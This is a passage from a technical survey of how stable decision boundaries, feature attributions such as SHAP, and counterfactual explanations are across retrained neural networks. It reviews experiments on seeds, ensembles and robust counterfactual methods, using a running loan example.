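| ViT | 75.49 | 57.0–63.0 | 86.94 | 78.44 | 75.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04 | 67.3–70.5 | 82.55 | 69.89 | 66.51 |

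On test images, agreement is well above the baseline for all three architectures with a known accuracy. Two ViTs agree on 86.9 percent of the images but can both be right on at most about 75.5 percent, so they make the same mistake on at least 11 percent. ViTs close more of the gap between chance and perfect agreement than ResNet-18s do, although their raw agreement is far lower.

Two ResNet-18s disagree on 4 percent of test images, but on 16 percent of the points in the planes and nearly the same share of altered photographs. There is therefore less reason to expect an explanation of how decisions change around an image to transfer than agreement on the test set suggests.

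Blends of images have no correct class, so accuracy cannot be used to calculate a baseline for agreement on the planes. Some agreement is expected, since every plane contains three training images that most networks classify correctly. But the convolutional architectures had maps similar to one another, while the ViT, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed substantially from them and from each other. Fitting the same images is therefore not enough to produce the same map, and the similarity between seeds is an effect of the architecture and training.

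The score also depends on the network's architecture and how it is trained. The widest convolutional network had the highest score in the comparison. Somepalli and colleagues got 79.8 percent when they trained ResNet-18 with the optimizer Adam, 83.7 percent with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and 87.2 percent when they added SAM, a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, brought the two networks' maps closer together in almost every combination they tried.

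### Networks that only just fit their training data

At certain sizes, retrained networks no longer have similar decision boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with widths from k = 1 to the standard k = 64, after giving 20 percent of the training images a random wrong label. Test error was highest at about k = 10, where the network has barely enough capacity to fit most of its training data. At that width, the decision regions broke into many small fragments that differed between seeds.

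Networks much narrower or much wider than k = 10 had few regions and high reproducibility scores. At k = 10, the wrongly labelled images lay just inside the boundaries of their assigned classes' regions, while at k = 64 they lay in the middle of larger, smoother regions. The scores dropped in the same way near k = 10 when the initial weights were fixed and only the data order changed. With correct labels, the dip was much smaller.

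The narrow networks are an exception to the link between agreement and accuracy, because they gave similar maps even where they fitted the data poorly. The drop near k = 10 matters more for explanations, because it shows that two networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure can still have quite different boundaries if they are just large enough to fit the data. The standard ResNet-18 is much wider than this for CIFAR-10, but the width needed for a perfect fit depends on the data, and was much greater with wrong labels than without them.

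### Far from the data

Planes through images of random pixels or photographs with shuffled pixels looked very different, and most maps had almost no structure. DenseNet, for example, classified all the random-pixel images as birds, while the ViT classified them as frogs or automobiles.

Somepalli and colleagues explain the uniform maps with a theorem. If a score between 0 and 1 changes slowly enough with the input, it must be nearly constant over most of the space. For example, if raising the score from 0 to 1 in 3,072 dimensions takes a change of at least a tenth of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, then at least 99 percent of random-pixel images have a score within 0.2 of the median. But the scores of ordinary networks change much faster than this. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) reduced the accuracy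 of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 95 to 2 percent with changes of length 0.25, while the distance from black to white is about 55. When scores change this fast, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, so the uniform maps still need an explanation.

Retrained networks can choose different classes even when each network's map is uniform. Hacohen and colleagues tested their 27 ResNet-50s on images of random pixels, computer-generated photographs and photographs from another dataset. The networks always agreed more than chance would predict, but they agreed less on images that were less like the training data. An audit that samples only ordinary inputs can miss these disagreements.

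### What a plane cannot show

Every point in one of these planes is a blend of training images, and blending preserves some patterns exactly. Deposits equal salary in all the lender's files, so they are also equal in every blend of three applicants. Networks A and B would therefore agree everywhere on every such map and score 100 percent. Similarly, a corner pixel that is black in every training image is black in every blend, so the maps cannot show that networks trained from two seeds have different weights on it.

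Even where the training data vary in every direction, a plane covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions. An image can look far from the boundary on the map but be very close to it in a direction the map leaves out. Paiton and colleagues looked for such directions by finding the shortest change that altered the network's decision, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions per image. For the ResNet-50, changes of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still cut accuracy to about 10 percent. The nearest counterfactual for an image is likely to lie in one of these directions, and a plane through the image and two other random photographs will hardly ever contain it.

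The score also measures how much of a map two networks disagree on, but not how their boundaries differ. Disagreement on 16 percent of a map could come from a slight shift in the same boundary, which might change a counterfactual only a little, or from a whole region that only one network has.

### How far away the boundary is

Paiton and colleagues checked whether their distances depend on the seed. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five seeds for ordinary training and five for adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network harder to fool. The distances varied less between seeds for a single image than between images for a single seed. They therefore used only one seed for each CIFAR-10 network. The check is evidence that the distances are stable on an easy dataset, but it does not establish that they are stable on CIFAR-10.

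Two networks can also have different boundaries even when an input is equally far from both. An applicant whose deposits and salary are both 1,800 is exactly 200 away from the boundary of A and from the boundary of B, but the shortest paths to the two boundaries are at right angles. Showing that a counterfactual transfers would require comparing the directions as well as the distances, or testing the changed input on the other network.

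*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that the percentage of same-class MNIST image pairs that meet a geometric criterion is also stable across trained networks. Over five seeds, it ranged from 88.8 to 89.0 percent for a fully connected network and from 96.7 to 97.0 percent for a convolutional one, although it varied widely before training. Like an average distance, this percentage can be the same for networks whose boundaries lie in different places.

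Certified local robustness, by contrast, can vary widely between seeds. An input is certifiably robust if a program can prove that the decision stays the same everywhere within a chosen distance of it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 percent over ten seeds and a gap of 83 percent between the best and the worst. It compares this with an earlier experiment in which the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 percent and a gap of 0.5 percent over 50 seeds. A proof can fail even when no boundary is near, so the boundaries may not have moved by as much as the large gap suggests. But the gap does mean that such a proof may succeed for one network and fail for another with almost the same accuracy.

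## Retraining experiments on feature attributions

Retrained networks make the same decision on most ordinary inputs, but attributions depend on scores and gradients, which can differ even where the decisions agree. Researchers measure how much attributions differ in practice by training a network many times and computing them for every copy.

### The design and its measures

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

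1. Train several networks that differ only in the random seed or in one source of chance.
2. Compute attributions for every network on the same test inputs, with the same method and settings.
3. Compare the attributions of each pair of networks, input by input.
4. Average the results over inputs and pairs.

Some researchers leave out inputs on which the two networks make different decisions. Otherwise, some of the difference between the networks' attributions could come from the difference in their decisions.

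The results depend heavily on the measure in step 3. A common choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which for d features is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σδᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)),

where δᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that two attributions have in common. For unrelated attributions, it is k/d on average.

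Suppose three networks reject the same loan applicant, with attributions of the following sizes:

| Feature | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Salary | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Age of account | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Number of cards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Years at address | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Network 1 has a rank correlation of 0.6 with both network 2 and network 3. But networks 1 and 2 differ only in how they rank features that hardly matter, while network 3 relies on account age where network 1 relies on deposits. Top-2 overlap captures this difference, since it is 100 percent between networks 1 and 2 and 50 percent between networks 1 and 3.

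Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, use a third measure. They train a logistic regression to tell which of two networks an attribution came from. If its accuracy is M, they define the separability of the two networks as 2·|M − 0.5|. They define the consistency of a group of networks as 1 minus the average separability of its pairs, so consistency is 100 percent if the regression does no better than guessing (M = 0.5) for every pair, and 0 if it is always right.

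This measure detects differences well but does not show how large they are. Suppose one network gives the top-left pixel an attribution of 0 for every image, and another always gives it 0.001. A classifier could separate their attributions perfectly, which would make the consistency 0, although nobody could see the difference on a heat map.

### The first experiments

Watson and colleagues trained networks to classify MNIST digits and to sort 77,483 chest X-rays by whether the patient had fluid in the lungs. They varied the random seed, the order of the data and, for some networks, the dropout rate. SHAP attributions on MNIST had a consistency of between 0 and 7 percent for five types of single network, even though accuracy barely changed between runs of most of them. On the X-rays, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 reached 33 percent, possibly in part because all its runs started from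 the same pretrained weights.

Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, had a consistency of 94 percent on MNIST. Training one is a convex problem with, in principle, a single best solution regardless of the seed or data order, so the experiment compared nearly identical models.

The low figures for networks show that their attributions differed systematically but, for the reason given above, not by how much. It is also unclear how much the classifier overfitted. Watson and colleagues describe M as the average training accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation, which could mean accuracy on attributions the classifier had already seen or on held-out ones. M was exactly 0.5 when they compared a network with itself, but this does not rule out overfitting, because every attribution then appears twice with opposite labels and no classifier can do better than chance.

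*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet et al., 2022) studied SHAP values on three risk assessment datasets. Models with very similar test performance could give inconsistent and even contradictory explanations for the same person. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama et al., 2023), a Bank of England working paper, compared deep learning models that differed only slightly in settings such as the seed. Their predictions were similar, but their explanations were not. Simpler interpretable models reached similar accuracy with stable explanations.

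### Initial weights, data order and dropout

Apicella and colleagues tested which source of randomness changes the explanations. They compared attributions within their pools of 100 networks, varying the initial weights, data order and dropout separately or together. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets (recordings of spoken letters, handwritten digits reduced to 64 numbers, and artificial waveforms) and ResNet-20s on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and the clothing photographs of Fashion-MNIST).

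The experiments included only networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best in the pool, and compared attributions only where two networks chose the same class. They measured top-k overlap, with k between 5 and 25 percent of the features. They repeated the comparison with four attribution methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which covers part of the input and measures the change in the score.

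On the tabular datasets, explanations generally overlapped least when the networks started from different weights, and more when only the data order or the dropout differed. When all three varied, overlap was about as low as with different initial weights alone. These results were consistent across the four attribution methods. Different initial weights also caused the most disagreement between the networks' decisions on these datasets.

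The lender's linear model suggests a reason. When deposits and salary are always equal, the initial weights alone determine how much each feature contributes to the score, regardless of the order of the files. Features in real tables are rarely equal, but many are strongly correlated, which could produce a weaker form of the same effect.

A developer could thus make attributions more stable from one network to the next by starting every training run from the same weights, but the attributions would then all depend on one arbitrary draw of those weights. Apicella and colleagues used a single draw (seed 0) whenever they held the initial weights fixed, so they did not test whether other draws would give equally stable attributions.

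On the image datasets, the three sources of chance differed much less in their effect. All the image networks were ResNet-20s and all the tabular ones were fully connected, so the experiment does not show whether the images or the architecture explain this. Apicella and colleagues suggest that accidental overlap may play a part, because the top 10 percent of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values and the top 10 percent of a small table only a few. But two unrelated attributions overlap by 10 percent on average regardless of the number of features, so having more features cannot by itself raise the average overlap.

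The tolerance had almost no effect on overlap for images. Attributions differed about as much among networks very close to the best accuracy as among networks up to 3 points below it. Keeping only the most accurate networks would therefore not make the explanations more similar.

### One kind of explanation or several

Average overlap does not show how the explanations of many networks are distributed. They could scatter around one typical explanation, or fall into two groups that rely on different features. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, proposes a test for such groups and has filed a provisional patent application for it. The test works as follows:

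1. Train a network many times with different seeds on the same data.
2. Train a reference classifier and select the test inputs to which it gives a probability near 0.5, so that they lie close to its decision boundary.
3. Average each network's SHAP values over these inputs and scale the result to length 1. Each network is now one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are features.
4. Divide the points into two, three or more groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
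5. Calculate the silhouette score of each division. For one point, this is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to points in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. If the highest average score reaches a threshold, accept that division. Otherwise, treat all the points as one cluster.

On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, Bensmail found one cluster. On Adult Income, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, 200 networks formed two clusters with each of five ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. Accuracy was about 85 percent throughout, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points. The entropies Bensmail reports imply that the smaller cluster contained between 34 and 41 percent of the networks.

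The clusters differed most in the attribution to capital gains, which was strongly negative in one and weakly negative in the other. Most people in this dataset report no capital gains, so a network that relies heavily on this feature lowers most people's scores. The clusters therefore probably differ in how much weight their networks give to capital gains. In one example, two networks from different clusters gave the same person probabilities of about 0.500 that differed by only 0.0001, but their attributions to capital gains, age and marital status differed substantially.

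This is good evidence that attributions on Adult Income vary a lot between seeds, but weaker evidence that they fall into two distinct groups. The silhouette score can be high even when there is no gap between groups. If points lie evenly along a straight line and k-means cuts the line in half, the average score is about 0.63, which is higher than all five scores for Adult Income (0.41 to 0.57).

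The same problem appears in another of Bensmail's experiments, which varied the strength of the penalty on large weights in logistic regression on the breast cancer data. The test reported two clusters, even though the explanations moved along what the paper describes as a continuous trajectory. The lender's classifiers also form a continuous family, from A, which uses only deposits, to B, which uses only salary. If training runs were spread evenly over this family, the test could report two kinds of explanation there too.

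A result of one cluster means only that k-means found no convincing division, which also happens when the points form a wide, round cloud. So to know whether an explanation transfers, one also needs the typical distance between points.

### Comparisons across types of model

The largest set of comparisons, by Thackshanaramana, covers 24 tabular datasets but contains no neural networks. It compares four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and logistic regression. For each dataset and each of three seeds, Thackshanaramana selected the test inputs on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68 percent on average, and calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP values of each of the ten pairs of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

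The correlation was below 0.5, the threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4 percent of pairs and below 0.3 in 18 percent. It averaged 0.68 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 for pairs of a tree-based model and a logistic regression. The choice of measure again makes a large difference, since 76.8 percent of pairs differed in at least one of their three most important features, while 8 percent had none of the three in common.

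Thackshanaramana examined 200 people in the Adult Income dataset for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. The most important features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. A fairness auditor who looked only at these features would suspect sex-based decisions in the logistic regression model but not in the XGBoost model.

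The 35.4 percent figure is weak evidence about retrained networks, because every pair consists of two different algorithms. Thackshanaramana also compared models that differed only by seed. On 20 datasets with a fixed training-test split, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with no variation, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. Thackshanaramana concludes that variation between training runs explains none of the disagreement.

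The simpler cause of the perfect correlation is that XGBoost, at its default settings, builds every tree from all the training examples and all the features, so two seeds produce essentially the same model and therefore the same SHAP values. The same holds for logistic regression, which has one best solution. Neural networks, however, become different models when trained from different seeds.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does include neural networks:

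| Pair | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7 |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0 |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4 |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1 |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8 |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9 |

Explanations from two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those from a linear model and a tree-based one. Thackshanaramana attributes this to chance in training and calls it a limitation of the paper's main claim, that the type of model determines the explanation. The paper does not specify how the networks in a pair differed, so they may not have been similarly trained in the strict sense.

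Agreement between models also varied between inputs, and was partly predictable. Thackshanaramana defines an input's reliability score as the average correlation over all pairs of models. When the score calculated from four of the five models was above 0.7, the fifth agreed with them 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it was below 0.5. These figures come from the same data as the thresholds, so they may be optimistic. But a developer could calculate this score from several retrained networks to estimate which explanations would hold after another retraining.

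### Noise from the explanation method

Two attributions can differ even when they describe the same network. An exact SHAP value requires an average over every subset of the other features and over all the background data, so most programs estimate it from samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a loan applicant whom a network confidently rejects. In one run, SHAP's three most important features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same network and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history.

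In a retraining experiment, noise from the explainer looks like a difference between networks. Hwang and colleagues therefore used one seed to train the model and another to select the 100 background examples from which SHAP fills in unknown features. They changed only the training seed to measure the difference between models, and only the background seed to measure the explainer's noise. They ran SHAP five times for each setting, with tree-based models and neural networks, on four tabular datasets.

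Differences between models were generally larger than the explainer's noise on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, but the noise was larger on the two large ones, with about 45,000 people each. This fits the earlier finding that retrained networks make more similar decisions as the training set grows.

The explainer chooses feature subsets at random, and the second seed does not fully control that choice, so it could have distorted the comparison. For Kernel SHAP, the version in the main results, this should matter only for the smaller credit dataset. The program evaluated up to 1,024 subsets, which is enough to cover every feature subset in the other three datasets because they have at most ten features.

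The noise often changed which feature ranked first. For one type of neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a large dataset about late payments, the most important feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons between two runs. On the two small datasets, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in 96 to 97 percent of runs.

Hwang and colleagues also measured the ordinary distance between attributions, and the explanations seemed stable by that measure. Almost no pairs were further apart than a random reference model would predict. But by the same kind of test, 10 to 65 percent of pairs on Give Me Some Credit shared too few of their top three features. Small changes can reorder features that have similar attributions. The exact percentages mean little on their own, because Hwang and colleagues chose the settings of their reference models to roughly match the variation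 they had observed.

Attributions were usually more stable for confident predictions (those with a large margin) than for uncertain ones, but several types of model showed the opposite on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

When attributions are compared by squared distance, a researcher can subtract the explainer's noise. Let σₘ² be the variance of the attributions between models and σₑ² the variance between runs of the explainer on one model, and suppose the two sources of variation are independent. The expected squared distance is then 2σₑ² between two explanations of one network and 2(σₘ² + σₑ²) between explanations of two networks, so the difference, 2σₘ², is due to the models. This subtraction does not work for rank correlation or top-k overlap, but a researcher can still explain one network twice and report the result next to the comparison between networks.

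The experiments differ in how well they meet this standard. Thackshanaramana used an exact method for tree-based models and a sampled one for logistic regression, and reported a variance of 0.007 between runs of the sampled method and 0.145 between models. Bensmail argues that noise in SHAP cannot explain the clusters because SHAP is deterministic for a fixed model, but this is true only of exact SHAP values, not sampled ones. Noise is still an unlikely cause, because Bensmail used the same background data for every network and averaged over many inputs. Explaining a single network 200 times would show whether noise produces the clusters.

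### Explaining an ensemble

One proposed fix is to train many networks and explain them as an ensemble. In the simplest version, the ensemble's score is the average of its members' scores. For gradients, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values, the ensemble's attribution is then the average of its members' attributions, so it needs no separate calculation.

Averaging makes explanations more consistent for the same reason that it makes any measurement more consistent. For a given input, let σ² be the variance of the attributions over training runs, added up over all features. The expected squared distance is

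- 2σ² between the attributions of two single networks,
- 2σ²/n between the average attributions of two separate ensembles of n networks, and
- σ²(1 + 1/n) between an ensemble's average and the attribution of a network outside it.

With 20 networks in each ensemble, the squared distance between two ensembles is a twentieth of that between two single networks. But the squared distance from an ensemble to a single network outside it is still 1.05σ², compared with 2σ² between two single networks. The ensemble's explanation is therefore a better guess about an unknown network than another single network's explanation would be. Most of the remaining error is the unknown network's own difference from the average, which adding more members to the ensemble does not remove.

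Black, Leino and Fredrikson's selective ensembles take a vote and abstain when it is too close. For each input, the method works as follows:

1. Train n networks with random seeds and let each one choose a class.
2. Count the votes for the most popular class and for the runner-up.
3. Calculate how probable a division at least this uneven would be if each of these votes were a fair coin toss.
4. If this probability is at most α, return the winning class. Otherwise, abstain.

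With ten networks and α = 0.05, a vote of 9 to 1 has a p-value of 0.021, so the ensemble returns a prediction. A vote of 8 to 2 has a p-value of 0.11, so it abstains. Five networks are too few for this α, since even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625.

The test ensures that the ensemble has at most an α chance of returning a class other than the one that training would produce most often. If two selective ensembles give different answers, at least one must have made this mistake, so the probability of contradictory answers is at most 2α. On several benchmark datasets, Black and colleagues found no contradictory answers, with abstention rates as low as 1.5 percent. Attributions averaged over each ensemble were also more consistent than those of single networks.

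The guarantee covers only decisions. Black and colleagues prove that models can agree on every decision and still have unrelated gradients, so the improvement in attributions is an experimental finding, and it comes from averaging. Voting and averaging can also lead to different decisions. If three networks give an applicant scores of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, with a threshold of 0, the vote is two to one for approval but the average score is negative. An average of the three attributions would then explain a rejection, although the majority vote approved the loan.

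In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to build an ensemble with less computation. To obtain many good networks without training each one from scratch, they used earlier findings about how the training loss varies around trained networks and along paths between them. On five financial datasets, ensembles made explanations considerably more similar.

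Watson and colleagues report less encouraging results. On MNIST, an ensemble of ten ResNets reached a consistency of 22 percent, compared with 0 percent for a single ResNet-18. On the chest X-rays, an ensemble of three DenseNets reached 34 percent, barely above the 33 percent for a single network, although its accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher. An ensemble of three reduces the typical difference between attributions only by a factor of about 1.7, which may not improve the measured consistency if the classifier used to measure it detects very small differences.

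A more basic objection is that the explanation describes the ensemble, which may not make the decisions. Suppose the lender trains 20 networks, half resembling A and half resembling B. The average attribution gives deposits and salary equal weight. Using it, the lender would tell the applicant with 1,800 of each to raise her deposits by 400, which is twice the increase she needs if the lender uses A and doesn't help her if it uses B. Two lenders who did this would give her the same explanation, and it could be wrong in both cases. Bensmail calls an average that matches none of the individual models a ghost explanation.

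A selective ensemble would not alert the lender either, because all 20 networks agree on every file and the ensemble would answer for each one. It would abstain only for someone like the applicant with a lodger, on whom A and B disagree.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar trade-off within SHAP. Replacing the random background examples with 100 representative points from k-means made repeated explanations much more alike. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 percent of the resulting explanations differed from those based on the full background data by more than the reference level for the top three features. For a decision tree, 89 percent did, compared with 6 percent with random background examples.

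The objection no longer holds if the lender also uses the ensemble to make decisions. The explanation then describes the right model, and it should transfer fairly well to another ensemble trained in the same way, but the lender has to train and run all the members. If a single network makes the decisions, its own attribution is more faithful, and the ensemble mainly helps estimate how much that attribution depends on the seed. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation alongside any average attribution, or how often each feature appears among the top k. In the lender's case, deposits would come first in half of the networks and salary in the other half, which readers couldn't tell from the average of 50 percent each.

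## Tests of counterfactual explanations on retrained networks

Counterfactual explanations allow a more direct test than attributions, because comparing attributions requires choosing a measure, and the result can depend on that choice. A counterfactual is a changed input that is meant to lie on the other side of the decision boundary, so a researcher can give it to a retrained network and check whether the decision is the same. If the two networks had identical boundaries, they would agree on every counterfactual.

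### The invalidation rate

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, define the invalidation rate of a counterfactual x_c as

IV(x_c, Θ) = E[ 1{F(x_c; θ′) ≠ F(x_c; θ)} ], with θ′ drawn from Θ.

Here F(x; θ) is the class a network with weights θ gives to x, Θ is the distribution of weights retraining can produce, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In practice, the rate is the share of retrained networks that decide differently on x_c. Other papers report validity, the share that still give the desired class.

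The test uses only the changed input, so a counterfactual can pass even when the retrained network would approve the applicant without any changes. A low invalidation rate therefore shows that the advice still works, but not that the boundary has stayed in the same place.

### Two parallel boundaries

Suppose the lender retrains network A, and the copy's threshold for deposits is 2,050 euros instead of 2,000. The two boundaries are parallel lines 50 euros apart. If an applicant raises her deposits from 1,800 to 2,000, A approves her, but the copy doesn't approve her until they reach 2,050. In general, if the copy's boundary is parallel to the original and lies a distance δ beyond it, a counterfactual transfers only if it overshoots the original boundary by at least δ.

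Many methods look for the smallest change that flips the model's decision, so their counterfactuals barely cross the threshold. If retraining is as likely to raise the threshold as to lower it, such a counterfactual fails on about half of the retrained networks. An invalidation rate of 50 percent can therefore occur even when the boundaries are nearly identical. A small overshoot can greatly reduce this rate. If the thresholds of retrained networks follow a bell curve around 2,000 with a standard deviation of 30, an overshoot of 50 lowers the rate to about 5 percent.

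Overshooting does not help if the boundaries run in different directions, as when the lender replaces A with B, which decides on salary.

The failure rate can also be far above one half, because the search picks a direction in which one network's boundary is unusually close. Suppose an input can change in ten directions, and the distances to the boundary are independent across directions and networks, all with the same distribution. The search picks the direction with the shortest distance. A retrained network's boundary has only a 1 in 11 chance of being at least as close in that direction, so the counterfactual fails 91 percent of the time. The distances in real networks are not independent, which weakens the effect.

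### Networks with a new seed or one fewer training example

Black and colleagues ran the test on six tabular datasets about credit, medicine and epileptic seizures. For each dataset, they trained a base network and used several methods to find counterfactuals for the validation inputs. They then trained 100 networks with new random seeds and another 100 with the base network's initial weights but one training example removed.

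Retraining with a new seed invalidated between 30 and 77 percent of the counterfactuals found by searching for the smallest change. Removing a single training example invalidated between 27 and 64 percent. The highest rate was 94 percent, for a different search method on the seizure data. Tiny shifts of the boundary could explain rates near 50 percent, but 94 percent suggests that this method found places where only the base network's boundary was close.

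Earlier work on simpler models recommended choosing counterfactuals further from the original input. Black and colleagues argue that this is unreliable in deep networks because the boundary has many pieces, and moving away from one piece may bring an input closer to another. They prove that this can happen in a network with a single hidden layer. Under a mild condition on two pieces of the boundary, there is a point that lies exactly on one piece and is at least as far from the other as the original input is.

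They also measured how well distance predicts the invalidation rate of individual counterfactuals. It explained at most 6 percent of the variance on five of the six datasets and at most 17 percent on the sixth. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance from the original input includes both the distance to the boundary and the overshoot. An applicant with deposits of 500 has to add 1,500 to reach A's boundary, while one with 1,950 who adds 100 overshoots it by 50. The first change is much larger but more likely to fail, even though the boundary is straight.

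A comparison between methods is more convincing because each method explained the same inputs. On the Taiwanese credit data, a method designed to keep counterfactuals close to the data moved inputs by 2.82 on average and had an invalidation rate of 53 percent when networks were retrained with new seeds. A simple gradient search moved them by 0.75 and had a rate of 24 percent.

### Local smoothness and Stable Neighbor Search

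Black and colleagues propose looking for counterfactuals where the network is confident and its score changes slowly. A function h satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant K in a region if

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖

for all x and x′ in that region. K is thus a limit on how steep the function can be, so a high score and a small K together keep the boundary away in every direction.

Their theorem supports this idea only indirectly. It assumes that retraining changes only the last layer, and by a limited amount. Under that assumption, the average gradient along a set of points changes by at most an amount proportional to K. As they acknowledge, this does not bound the invalidation rate.

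Stable Neighbor Search turns the idea into a procedure:

1. Find a counterfactual with any existing method.
2. Consider the points x′ within a fixed distance of it that the network puts in the same class.
3. For each x′, average the network's probability for the desired class along the straight line from the all-zero input to x′, using ten points on the line.
4. Use gradients to find the x′ with the highest average.

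If the probability jumps from low to high just before x′, most of the line has a low probability and the average is low. The average therefore favours points that the network reaches well before the end of the line. But it takes no account of slopes in other directions, and the all-zero input is an arbitrary starting point. The case for the method rests on its results:

| Dataset | Smallest change: invalidation with new seed (%) | After Stable Neighbor Search (%) | Smallest change: distance | After Stable Neighbor Search |
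|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56 | 6 | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Seizure | 77 | 13 | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| Cardiotocography | 49 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 61 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 72 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.68 |

The improvement is large on every dataset, so most of these failures were avoidable. However, the changes became about 40 percent longer on German Credit and more than fifteen times as long on HELOC. A counterfactual that far beyond the boundary is safe to follow, but it is little help in locating the boundary.

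### A guarantee and its assumptions

Some earlier methods assumed that retraining changes a network's weights only slightly. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, reject this assumption, because networks with very different weights can make almost the same predictions. They make assumptions about the outputs instead. Let m(x) be the original network's probability of approval and M(x) that of a randomly retrained one. They call the change of model naturally occurring if

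1. the average of M(x) over all retrainings equals m(x) for every x,
2. every M satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the same constant γ, and
3. the variance of M(x) is small wherever x resembles the data.

To assess a counterfactual x, they draw k points xᵢ from a normal distribution around it, with standard deviation σ in each feature. Its stability is

R = (1/k) Σ (m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖).

Stability is high if the original network gives a high probability throughout the neighbourhood and γ is small. The theorem states that, for a small ε,

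Pr(M(x) ≥ R − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γₘ + γ)²σ²)),

where γₘ is the Lipschitz constant of the original network. If R − ε is at least 0.5, a retrained network will therefore approve x with high probability.

The theorem's guarantee depends mainly on one more condition, that the average difference between m and M around x is less than ε/2 for every possible retrained network. Given this and the Lipschitz condition, M(x) cannot fall more than ε/2 below the expected value of R. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the random choice of the k points, so the bound approaches certainty as k grows, however much retrained networks vary elsewhere. The theorem therefore covers retrainings that roughly preserve the average probability around the counterfactual, but it gives no estimate of how often retraining does so.

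The assumption that the original network m equals the average of all retrainings is also hard to defend. m comes from a single training run, and runs differ from one another, so they can't all equal the average. If a network has an unusual bulge in its approval region, it differs from the average there, and counterfactuals that end in the bulge are the most likely to fail on retrained networks. The assumption would be much more reasonable if m were the average of a large ensemble.

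γ is also usually unknown, and even a moderate value makes the guarantee useless. The cardiotocography data have 21 features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the sampled points lie about 0.45 from x on average. If γ is above 1.1, the expected stability is below 0.5 even where the network predicts with complete confidence. A smaller σ reduces this penalty but also shrinks the neighbourhood, until the extra condition amounts to assuming that M(x) is close to m(x).

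For practical use, Hamman and colleagues replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|, which is easy to calculate but has no guarantee. Their method, T-Rex:I, adjusts a counterfactual to increase its score on this relaxed measure until the score reaches a chosen threshold. They tested it on 50 networks with new initial weights. Counterfactuals that made the smallest changes stayed valid in only 13.5 percent of cases on HELOC, 26.6 percent on German Credit and 19.7 percent on cardiotocography. With T-Rex:I, validity rose to between 98.5 and 100 percent. Stable Neighbor Search did about as well, but its changes were 7 percent larger on HELOC and 2.5 times as large on cardiotocography.

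These failure rates for the smallest changes are much higher than those Black and colleagues found on the same three datasets. The rate probably depends on how researchers train the networks and how soon the search stops after crossing the boundary, so no single rate measures how far boundaries move. Hamman and colleagues also tried using the nearest real case that the original network approved as the counterfactual. On HELOC, these cases remained valid only 51 percent of the time, so a counterfactual can fail even when it is realistic.

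### Retraining only the last layer

Many current systems use a large pretrained network, called an encoder, to turn each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train only a small classifier, called a head, on these embeddings. Heads trained on the same embeddings might have similar counterfactuals, since they share the encoder, which makes up most of the system.

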